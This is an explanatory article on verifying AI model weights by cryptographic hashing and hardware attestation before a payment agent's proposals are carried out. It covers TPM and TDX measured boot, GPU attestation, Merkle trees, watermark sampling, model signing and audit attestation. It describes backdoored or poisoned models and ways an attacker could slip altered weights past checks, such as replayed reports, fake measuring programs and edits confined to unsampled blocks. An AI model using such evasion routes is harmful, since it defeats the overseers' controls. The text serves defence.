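# Checking an AI model's hash before acting on its decisions: attestation, poisoning and the isolation of agents

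## Models, agents, hashes and the trusted computing base

Some AI systems can now send messages, edit files and move money. Checking a model's hash is a way to make sure that the model behind such an action is the approved one. A trusted part of the computer calculates the hash, a short fingerprint of the loaded model, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. If the two differ, the action does not go ahead. Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, which has long used checks of this kind on operating systems.

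### What a model file holds

A large language model, the kind of model behind most current agents, has an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. The weights are the numbers in those tables. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data.

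A model file stores the weights as long arrays, each with a name, a shape and a number format. Smaller files beside it usually hold the settings for the architecture and the tokenizer, which converts text into the integers that the model works on. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 14 gigabytes. These files are ordinary data, so any tool that can fingerprint a file can fingerprint a model. But nobody can read through 14 gigabytes of weights and work out what the model will do with a given invoice.

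### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every task), its tools, its memory and the software that lets it act. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools.

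The software runs in a loop in which the model picks a tool, the software calls it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks again. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary. This single request can trigger an email search, a retrieval and a write to local storage.

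The parts of an agent often come from different suppliers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's compliance agent that summarizes sensitive employee data. The company wrote the agent's control logic, but the model belongs to an outside provider. The company adds its own LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the model behaves without rewriting the main file. The agent also depends on a second agent, which fetches records and calls a fraud-scoring service. A change in any of these parts can change what the compliance agent does, but only some of them are weights. Two different agents can also use the same weights with different system prompts.

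### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a fixed-length output, the digest. One of the definitions in NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* calls the digest a fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a five-letter word or a 14-gigabyte model. This digest is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

The tutorial *Understanding SHA-256 Hash* gives two digests that anyone can recompute:

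| Input | First letter in binary | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| hello | 01101000 | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 01001000 | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The inputs differ by a single bit, but their digests differ in 125 of 256 bits, about as many as two unrelated random numbers would. The distance between two digests therefore gives no information about how much the files differ. Changing one weight produces the same kind of mismatch as substituting a wholly different model.

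Ordinary checksums also change when a file changes. As IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains, their designers had accidental errors in mind, and an attacker who edits a file on purpose can often adjust it until the checksum comes out right. A cryptographic hash has to withstand that attacker, and two of its properties matter most here:

- **Second-preimage resistance.** Given one file, it is computationally infeasible to find a different file with the same digest.
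- **Collision resistance.** It is computationally infeasible to find any two different files that share a digest.

Second-preimage and collision attacks differ in who chooses the first file. If a company has already approved a model, an attacker who wants to replace it must find another file with the same digest. This is a second preimage, and finding one by brute force takes around 2^256 attempts for a 256-bit digest. If the attacker supplies the model that the company is about to approve, they can prepare harmless and harmful versions together and look for any pair with the same digest. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried, so this search takes only about 2^128 attempts. That is still infeasible, but the smaller search is why a weak hash function tends to lose collision resistance first.

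Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are infinitely many possible files and only 2^256 digests. Both properties mean only that nobody can find such a match. This is an unproven assumption. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a small trusted program that records what agents do, lists the collision resistance of SHA-256 among its assumptions, along with working hardware.

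### Signatures

A digest can show that two files are the same, but engineers need a digital signature to show who approved them. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches both the digest and the signer, but can't use that key to produce such a signature. In the design of *Governable AI* (2025), a protected signing module receives the digest, signs it internally and exports only the signature, so the private key never leaves the module. An approved digest signed by a trusted party is a certified reference. The signature ties the signer to the exact bytes of the file but doesn't show how carefully the signer examined them.

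### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security rules to hold. "Trusted" means that the system depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. A bug in the TCB can break the rules, while anything outside it should be able to fail or behave maliciously without breaking them. Designers therefore try to keep the TCB small enough for people to inspect.

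For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes in the TCB the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that sits between a model and its tools. Its TCB includes the host components that intercept tool calls and deliver genuine approvals, and the paper warns that leaving the surrounding software out of the TCB does not remove the dependence on it.

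Software checks have to start with a component that the rest of the system relies on but cannot check, called the root of trust. It is usually hardware or code that the manufacturer has fixed in place. The root of trust checks the first software to load, which can check the next, and so on up to the operating system. Many computers have a security chip for this purpose, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). *Governable AI* cites Windows BitLocker and Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture as everyday uses of the technique.

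A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated region whose contents the host operating system cannot read or alter, within stated limits. It is useful when the model runs on someone else's machine. Bodea and colleagues built their system, Omega, on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips that offer such isolation. They assume an attacker who controls the cloud provider's entire software stack. Omega does not defend against physical attacks, denial of service, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

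A measurement is a digest that the TCB computes and records where later software cannot rewrite it. Attestation is a signed report of measurements that lets another party judge what a machine has loaded.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data, its weights, or the stored material an agent reads. Some kinds alter the model file after it has been approved, while others occur before approval or leave the file unchanged.

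A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model can behave normally on every other input, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing.

NIST lists both as risks of agent systems, along with the risk that a model pursues the wrong objective even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Does the model belong in the trusted computing base?

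Researchers disagree about this, and the answer affects how much a hash check can do.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. Its list of these components begins with the core model weights and the system prompt. Including the weights is hard to dispute under that definition, since anyone who can rewrite them can change what the agent tries to do. The same passage also describes the model as an untrusted code generator whose output must be validated before it is executed. The two statements are consistent if the system relies on the weights being unchanged but not on the output being correct.

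Christodorescu and colleagues agree that the model has become a central part of the TCB in many agent systems, and they see this as a problem. Classic TCB components are deterministic. For example, when a processor marks a region of memory as non-executable, code in that region never runs. Training a model never to do something gives a weaker result, which holds with some probability and depends on the input. If a model acting as the guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker will look for the other 1%. No one can fully interpret how a language model reaches its decisions, or prove that it will always enforce a policy. The researchers suspect that provable defences built on such a TCB may be impossible.

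Others conclude that the model should stay outside the TCB. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to an ordinary program that an operating system must contain even if the program is hostile. Its security argument is meant to hold across models, including one with a backdoor in its weights. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, place the policy engine, the sandbox controls and the audit records inside the TCB and the software that runs the language model outside. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) goes further and requires that no TCB component depend on a language model. This requirement is hard to meet in practice. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has language-model classifiers inside its TCB that decide what content reaches an agent and which actions the agent may take, and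 its list of limitations makes reducing its reliance on them a priority.

Bodea and colleagues take a middle position. They treat models, adapters and prompts as untrusted until the system has measured them and included them in the agent's attested identity. After that, they assume each component behaves according to its measurement and don't defend against its later compromise.

Part of this disagreement is about terms. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask what would do damage if corrupted, while *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* addresses what a designer should agree to rely on. There is also the practical question of how much a fixed rule can catch. A rule can cap the size of a payment and restrict who receives it, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the goods on an invoice arrived. If the agent makes that judgement and nothing else checks it, the company depends on the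 model for it, whether or not the design counts the model as part of the trusted computing base.

If the weights are inside the TCB, the system's security depends on them, so an altered weight is itself a breach, and without the hash check it could go undetected. A matching hash establishes which weights are running, but not how they will behave. If the model is outside the TCB, the other rules have to hold whatever model is running, and the hash check is one rule among several. It ensures that only approved models can propose actions, and it gives auditors a record of which model proposed what. The check matters most in the scheme of Bodea and colleagues, where the system relies on an untrusted component once it has been validated.

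On either view, the code that does the checking belongs inside the TCB, and the model's own output cannot establish that the model is trustworthy. *AGATE* states that an action should not be allowed on the grounds that the model's output describes it as safe or approved.

### An agent that proposes payments

For example, a company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent consists of a language model, a system prompt, a tool for reading invoices and a memory of past payments. It has no access to the bank. A controller holds the bank credentials. It is a small program inside the TCB and contains no language model. The controller acts as the verifier, checking attestations against certified references and issuing a verdict. It is also the gate, and carries out the agent's decision only if the verdict is favourable.

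Sharma and Shah treat a model's outputs as proposals, not commands, which describes the relationship well. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a prototype with a similar design. Before an agent runs, a monitor outside the model compares the running model, a tool's code and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. Enforcement added about 174 microseconds per request in a simulation without signed hardware reports. That figure can't include hashing a large model, because hashing 14 gigabytes takes seconds at the very least. The payment system therefore hashes its model once, when the model loads, and uses the recorded measurement afterwards.

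On an ordinary day it works like this:

1. Before deployment, the company's reviewers approve one version of the model. They compute its digest and sign it, which gives the controller its certified reference.
2. When the agent's machine starts, its TCB loads the model, hashes it and records the measurement.
3. An invoice for €1,840 arrives from a regular supplier. The agent reads it, finds the matching order and proposes a payment, giving the payee, the account, the amount and the invoice number.
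4. The controller asks the machine for an attestation. It checks the signature on the report and the signature on the certified reference, then compares the two digests.
5. All 256 bits agree. The controller sends €1,840 to the supplier and records the payment next to the digest of the model that proposed it.

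## How a trusted computing base measures and reports a model

In the payment example, the agent's machine hashes its model's weights at start-up, and the controller later asks for an attestation. The hash is only as reliable as the program that computed it, so the controller also needs evidence about that program and everything that ran before it.

### Measured boot

When the machine powers on, the processor runs the root of trust, which reads the next program (usually the firmware), hashes it, records the digest and only then starts it. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the operating system's kernel. This process, called measured boot, doesn't block anything. A machine with altered firmware still starts, but with a different record.

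That record has to survive whatever software loads later, including malicious software. The computer's security chip, the TPM, keeps it in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the register's current value:

`new = H(old || measurement)`

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. If the register starts at zero, three measurements give:

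`r1 = H(0 || firmware digest)`

`r2 = H(r1 || boot loader digest)`

`r3 = H(r2 || kernel digest)`

If an attacker has replaced the boot loader, the firmware hashes the fake one before starting it, so r2 is already wrong when the attacker's code takes control. That code can submit more measurements, but to reach the expected r3 it would have to find an input that hashes to a value chosen in advance, which is infeasible. Restarting the machine clears the register, but then the firmware measures the fake boot loader again.

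A wrong value in the register doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A verifier recalculates the value from the log and checks that it matches the register. The log can sit in ordinary memory because editing it would change the result.

On a rented cloud server, this chain would include a lot of the provider's software. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a kind of TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, shortens the chain. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used TDX to build an attestation system for language models. When the provider's software creates the virtual machine, a trusted Intel module hashes the machine's image, the file that holds its operating system and programs. The provider can start a different image, but it can't change the digest the module records.

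### From the virtual machine to the weights

TDX measures the virtual machine's image but not the model. A program inside the image reads the model's weights and hashes them. An attacker could build an image whose measuring program always returns the approved model's digest, whatever model is running. Chantasantitam and colleagues defend against this attack by checking the image's digest, which would no longer match the expected value. The controller therefore has to check the image before relying on what the image's programs report about the model.

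If the program hashes a model file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, anyone who controls the disk can swap the file between the two reads. In *PAL*M*, the program copies the model into the virtual machine's protected memory and hashes that copy, so the digest describes the weights the machine will use. The digest does not cover later changes to the copy.

### The challenge, the report and the checks

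Suppose an attacker runs the approved model on Monday and saves the signed report. On Tuesday they load a different model and send Monday's report to the controller. The signature is genuine and every digest is correct. To stop this, the controller sends a new random number, called a challenge or nonce, with each request, and the machine has to include it in the report.

With TDX, the exchange for a payment would go like this:

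1. The controller generates a challenge and sends it to the agent's machine.
2. A program inside the virtual machine places the challenge and the model's digest in the data field of a report.
3. The Intel module adds the digest of the virtual machine's image and a digest of its own code. The processor then computes a message authentication code over the report, which is a checksum made with a secret key.
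4. The provider's software carries the report to the quoting enclave, a separate isolated program that holds a signing key. The enclave checks the code, which would no longer match if anyone had edited the report on the way, and signs the report.
5. The machine returns the signed report, which Intel calls a quote.

The report needs both the authentication code and the signature because different parties check them. Checking the code requires access to the processor's secret key, which a controller elsewhere doesn't have, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

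*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model, and sets out what the recipient of a report has to check. The signature must trace back to the chip manufacturer's certificates, which rules out a forged report. The measurements must match reference values that the recipient trusts, which rules out the wrong software. The challenge must be fresh, so that an old report can't be reused. If all three checks pass, the recipient has evidence that approved software started inside a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE's design and the manufacturer's own security.

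Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled their protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a tool that checks mathematically whether an attacker can break a cryptographic protocol. The tool confirmed that, in their model, an attacker who controls the host machine and the network could not forge or replay a report that passes the checks. The proof assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described and leaves out physical attacks and side channels.

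### Who does what: the roles in RFC 9334

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines a common vocabulary for the parties involved in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard. The vocabulary does not depend on a particular processor or protocol, so the same roles apply to a TPM in a laptop and to a TDX machine in a data centre.

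If the agent's machine has an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip, the roles fall out as follows:

| Role | Task | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The agent's machine |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a verdict | The controller |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The controller, as the gate that makes the payment |
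| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | Intel and Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that the evidence should match | The company's reviewers for the model, and Intel and Nvidia for their own firmware |

One party can hold several roles, as the controller does here. A company with hundreds of agents might separate the roles and run a central verification service that sends each controller a signed verdict. The controllers would be simpler, but they would have to trust the service and check that its verdicts were recent.

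Keeping the endorser separate from the reference value provider helps identify what to fix when something goes wrong. If a manufacturer's signing key leaks, an attacker can produce convincing reports for machines that don't exist, and replacing the hardware would fix this. Replacing it wouldn't help if the company's reviewers approved a poisoned model, because the model would pass even though every report was genuine.

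### Merkle trees

SHA-256 processes a file in order because each step needs the output of the one before. This makes it slow for a large model and awkward to use when the weights are in dozens of files spread over several machines.

A Merkle tree removes the need to go in order. Software divides the data into blocks and hashes each block separately. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest remains, the root. For four blocks with digests h1 to h4:

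`root = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )`

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models on graphics chips (GPUs) using a Merkle tree with blocks of 8,192 bytes by default. A 140-gigabyte model would have about 17 million such blocks, and its tree would have 25 levels above them. Thousands of processor threads can hash different blocks at the same time.

The tree also suits the way developers store and update weights. Each file can have its own branch, so separate machines can hash separate files and combine only the short results. One signature on the root then covers every file. If an update changes a single block, the software has to recompute only that block's digest and the 25 digests above it. If the root doesn't match, an engineer who has the approved branch digests can trace the mismatch to the altered file, whereas a single hash of the whole model would show only that something had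 changed.

Gan and Ghodsi's method can also record a separate digest for every layer of a model, where a layer is one of the stages that the input passes through. When a developer fine-tunes a model, meaning that they train it further on new examples, and is supposed to leave most layers alone, an auditor can use these digests to check that those layers are unchanged. The signed record grows from 558 bytes with one digest for the whole model to about 294 kilobytes with a digest for each layer of a 932-layer image-recognition model.

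The root of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data. The reviewers who approve a model and the machine that loads it must therefore use the same block size, file order and treatment of a short final block. Otherwise, identical weights will produce different roots and the controller will refuse an approved model. The type of GPU shouldn't matter, since Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four different Nvidia GPUs computed identical digests.

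### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

Large models do most of their arithmetic on a GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. TDX protects the virtual machine on the main processor, but the GPU is outside its trust boundary by default. If the attestation covered only the processor, the provider could attach a GPU with altered firmware, and the virtual machine would send the correct weights to an unverified chip.

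Nvidia's H100 can produce its own attestation report. It measures its firmware and configuration, including whether its confidential computing mode is on. The report isn't enough by itself, because an attacker could obtain a genuine report from one H100 and send the model to another GPU.

*PAL*M* connects the two chips in two ways. As it starts, the virtual machine exchanges keys with the GPU using SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware devices. All their later communication depends on those keys, which ties the work to the GPU that proved its identity. The virtual machine also includes the GPU's attestation token among the measurements in its own report. The controller receives one quote covering the processor, the virtual machine, the model and the GPU, and rejects any quote without the token.

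The Tamarin model does not cover this link in detail. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the key exchange has already succeeded, treat the virtual machine and the GPU as a single unit, and exclude an attacker who physically swaps the GPU.

### What hashing costs

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing it takes 70 seconds, so the payment system does it only at start-up.

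Real systems can be slower. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested *PAL*M*, which can certify properties of training and evaluation as well as single answers, on a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and an Nvidia H100 NVL. They used SHA-256 and wrote the measuring code in Python. For one prompt, they recorded these times:

| Model | Size | Time spent hashing | Total without measurement | Total with measurement |
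|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 27.2 s | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 16.3 s | 22.1 s | 40.6 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7.15 GB | 14.6 s | 13.4 s | 29.9 s |

This works out at roughly half a gigabyte per second. At the rate for Llama, a 140-gigabyte model would need more than four minutes.

*PAL*M* gives an overhead of 66% for the single Llama prompt. This is a share of the total time, so the prompt took three times as long as it would have without measurement. In a chat session of 50 prompts, which needs only one hash of the model, the overhead with Llama fell to 11.4% of the total, slightly above the 11% limit that the abstract gives for common operations. In a fine-tuning run of four and a half hours, it was about 0.2%.

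Producing the attestation took 0.7 to 1.0 seconds in these inference tests, so the agent's machine can answer a new challenge for every payment in about a second, as long as the weights stay in protected memory.

Hashing is much faster on a GPU. Gan and Ghodsi compared an Nvidia RTX A6000 with a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. Their largest model was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. The processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. With the best arrangement of the Merkle tree, the GPU was between 11 and 269 times faster across the models and hash functions they tried.

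The 269-fold speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. No processor run took longer than 26 seconds, so the GPU must have finished in about a tenth of a second. The gain with SHA-256 was smaller, at most about 30 times on the A6000, because modern processors have special instructions that already make SHA-256 fast. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times. The method also uses little memory because it hashes each layer in place in GPU memory. For GPT2-XL it needed 54 megabytes beyond the model itself, while a simpler version that first copies all the layers into one block needed another 8.6 gigabytes.

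None of these models is near 140 gigabytes, and a model of that size wouldn't fit in the A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes software that can hash a model too large for a GPU's memory. The software loads one chunk into the GPU, hashes it, frees the memory and moves on to the next, then builds a Merkle tree from the chunks' digests. It can also divide a model among several GPUs and combine their results.

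Spoczynski and Melara claim that this cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. That is plausible, because the weights would take about three seconds to arrive at the 32 gigabytes per second they assume for the connection between the main memory and the GPU. Their claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte is harder to believe. The GPU would have to hash more than 1,000 gigabytes per second, while the A6000 can read its own memory at only 768. The fastest GPUs can read at about 3,000, so they would have to hash at more than a third of their reading speed. Gan and Ghodsi's timings are better evidence, because they report the hardware and models used and include a baseline.

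If nobody has attested the GPU, altered firmware could have produced the digest, however fast it was computed. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a later addition to their framework. That attestation depends on TDX Connect, an Intel extension that brings the GPU inside the virtual machine's protected boundary. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check is secure.

### Checking a sample

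A less demanding option is to check a few blocks chosen at random. With a Merkle tree, a verifier that holds the signed root can check one block using the 25 neighbouring digests on the block's path up the tree, which total 800 bytes.

The weakness is the chance of missing a change. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the blocks and the verifier samples k of them, each sampled block is clean with probability 1 − f. The chance that they are all clean is about:

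`(1 − f)^k`

For f = 0.02% and k = 100, the check would miss the change with probability 0.9998^100, or about 98%, even though 0.02% of a 140-gigabyte model is about 28 megabytes of altered weights.

A larger sample of 15,000 blocks cuts the chance of missing the change to 5%, and the verifier still reads only 123 megabytes. But this calculation depends on how widely the attacker spreads the edits. If the attacker can achieve their goal by editing a single block, which holds 4,096 weights at two bytes each, the same 15,000 samples will find the change less than once in a thousand tries. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to read 95% of the model, so it might as well hash everything.

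A full hash catches an edit of any size, so it's the better choice when the model loads. Hashing a sample of the model's blocks makes more sense as a repeated check while the model runs, because a full hash would take too long. The verifier must choose the blocks unpredictably, or an attacker will confine the changes to blocks that won't be checked.

### Watermarks in sampled layers

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling during operation, but checks for a watermark instead of comparing digests. The method is meant to let a device manufacturer ensure that its phones or other small devices run only the language model it installed. The TEE on such devices often has 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, far too little for the model. So the model runs outside the TEE, and a program inside the TEE inspects parts of it from time to time.

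Before shipping the device, the manufacturer adjusts the weights slightly to embed a secret string of bits, on average 20 per layer. For each layer, it also stores some inputs in encrypted form. When the layer processes one of these inputs, a secret matrix converts the output into the layer's share of the bits. After every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) the model generates, the TEE picks a few layers at random, runs them on the stored inputs and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the TEE stops the model and resets the device.

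Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion weights compressed to four or eight bits each. The device had an eight-core ARM processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, and they enlarged the protected area to 512 megabytes. Every watermarked model passed with all its bits correct. In the versions without a watermark, 56% to 81% of the bits were correct by chance, but no layer passed. The checks added about 9% to the time per token with four-bit weights and 8% with eight-bit weights, while running the whole model inside the TEE added 473% and 626%. The watermark barely affected the quality of the models' output.

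They also simulated an attacker by training an eight-billion-weight Llama model further on a set of toxic conversations. The layers that failed were exactly the ones they had changed, both when they changed four of the 32 and when they changed all of them.

Whether the device notices in time depends on which layers it samples. If a model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them and the TEE samples k layers in each of r rounds, the chance of escaping is:

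`P = [ C(L − t, k) / C(L, k) ]^r`

C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of L. If an attacker alters four layers of a 36-layer Qwen3 model and four layers are sampled per round, the attacker has a 61% chance of escaping one round. After ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, this falls to 0.7%. That may be fine for a long conversation, but a payment proposal could easily be shorter than 100 tokens and end before the first check. If the attacker alters only one layer, the chance of escaping all ten rounds is still about 31%.

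A watermark is also a looser test than a digest. It shows that a layer still gives the right bits on certain secret inputs, which many different sets of weights could do. Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks that retrained whole layers, which disturbs the bits, but did not test small edits designed to preserve them. They argue that an attacker can't make such edits without the secret inputs and matrices, which stay encrypted.

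The design also requires a trusted operating system, because the protected software relies on it to report any change to the memory that holds the model. Without those reports, an attacker could keep the watermarked model for the checks and run another one for the user. *PAL*M* assumes that the attacker may control the host machine completely. That assumption is safer for a controller that pays invoices based on a rented server's output, and a full digest computed inside an attested virtual machine suits such a controller better.

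## The certified reference: what is hashed and who vouches for it

In the payment example, the company's reviewers sign the digest of one model version, and the controller pays only when the running model matches it. The digest identifies the model but gives no reason to rely on it until somebody attaches a claim to it. The Trusted Computing Group (2026) argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* that a hash of any software becomes meaningful once it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

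"Certified" can mean that someone vouches for who published a file, how they produced it, or which tests it passed. These claims are independent, so a model from a well-known laboratory can still fail a safety test. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, separate training claims (the data, code and settings behind a model) from release claims (its name, file format, scan results and evaluations). They want every claim signed together with the model's digest, because otherwise a supplier could show the test report of one model and deliver another. Their position paper contains no measurements, but other researchers and companies have built systems for all three kinds of certification.

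### Who published the file

Model signing lets a publisher vouch for a model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a signing format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool hashes each of the model's files, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

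Anyone can sign a model, so the recipient has to specify whose signature they expect. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF working group, gives the example of Llama in *Signing the Future* (OpenSSF, 2026). Several accounts on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offer versions of it. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name isn't enough.

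The recipient has to trust the publisher and whoever connects the publisher's name to its key. OMS accepts company certificates, bare keys and the short-lived certificates described below. The chipmaker Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

Hashing a model takes much longer than signing its digest. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed the download of a 140-gigabyte file at 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. The download ran at only about 63 megabytes per second, which left the processor plenty of time to hash, so hashing would probably add a larger share on a faster connection. *Modelstamp* (2026),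 a tool that checks a model file before other software opens it, took 3.3 seconds for one gibibyte. At that rate, 140 gigabytes would take about seven minutes. Gan and Ghodsi measured 9 milliseconds to sign a single digest on a GPU.

A signature doesn't protect against changes made before signing. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model. Training then resumed from the corrupted copy. If the company had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid.

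### How the model was produced

In property attestation, a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the digests. The buyer then doesn't have to rely on the supplier's honesty, as it would with a statement the supplier wrote and signed about how it trained the model.

*Laminator* (2024) introduced this method for machine learning, using Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program. The method produces a bundle of attestations and certificates, which a verifier checks and turns into "property cards", verified versions of the short documents developers write to describe their models and data. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider the method efficient for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. But all of the computation has to stay inside one SGX enclave, which rules out large language models.

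Their own system, *PAL\*M*, removes this limit by using TDX virtual machines and attested GPUs. It also has to handle training sets too large for protected memory. The training program reads records in random order from a disk that an attacker may control, and an ordinary hash would give a different digest for every order. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the results with a function that ignores order, so the digest changes only if the records do.

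If the payment company's supplier fine-tuned a model on old invoices, the certificate would link the digests of the original model, the invoices and the finished model to the training operation. The company wouldn't need to see the invoices. It would compare their digest with a reference value from an authority it trusts, relying on that authority to identify what the digest stands for. It would also have to trust the Intel and Nvidia hardware. The measurement took about 0.2% of the time in the fine-tuning test described earlier. The certificate would still be valid if someone had poisoned the invoices.

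### Which tests it passed

*PAL\*M* can attest an evaluation as well as a training run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) focuses on evaluations in which the model provider and the auditor don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because a provider who had them could train the model on the answers.

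Each side first checks a TEE's attestation, then sends it encrypted material. The TEE decrypts the model and the test, runs the test in a sandbox and releases only the overall result. Its attestation links that result to the digests of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that it has loaded the audited version and signs a record linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

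The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B with its weights compressed to four bits, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor running the same compressed model and with a GPU running the uncompressed one:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
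|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, which in turn cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, although the paper's introduction gives 21.7 as the ratio between them. The enclave would need 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times. Even the prototype's speed may be acceptable for an audit done once per model version, but it would be painfully slow for handling every invoice.

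Every party has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe. It would also give an attacker more places to steal the weights and questions from, because one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

The version tested can also differ from the version in use. The design can attest the compression step, so a provider can audit a compressed version and argue that its score also applies to the full model. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the uncompressed model scored 58.9%. Part of that difference came from the two setups' context sizes, but a company that pays invoices would do better to insist on test results for the exact file it runs.

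### Transparency logs

Signing keys can leak, and employees can misuse them. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves their identity with an existing account and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public list whose operator can only add entries.

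The log is a Merkle tree like those used for hashing models, so the publisher can include with each model a short proof that the log contains the model's signature, and users can still check the model after the certificate expires. If the log's operator removed or edited an old entry, the root would no longer be consistent with the earlier roots that other people had kept.

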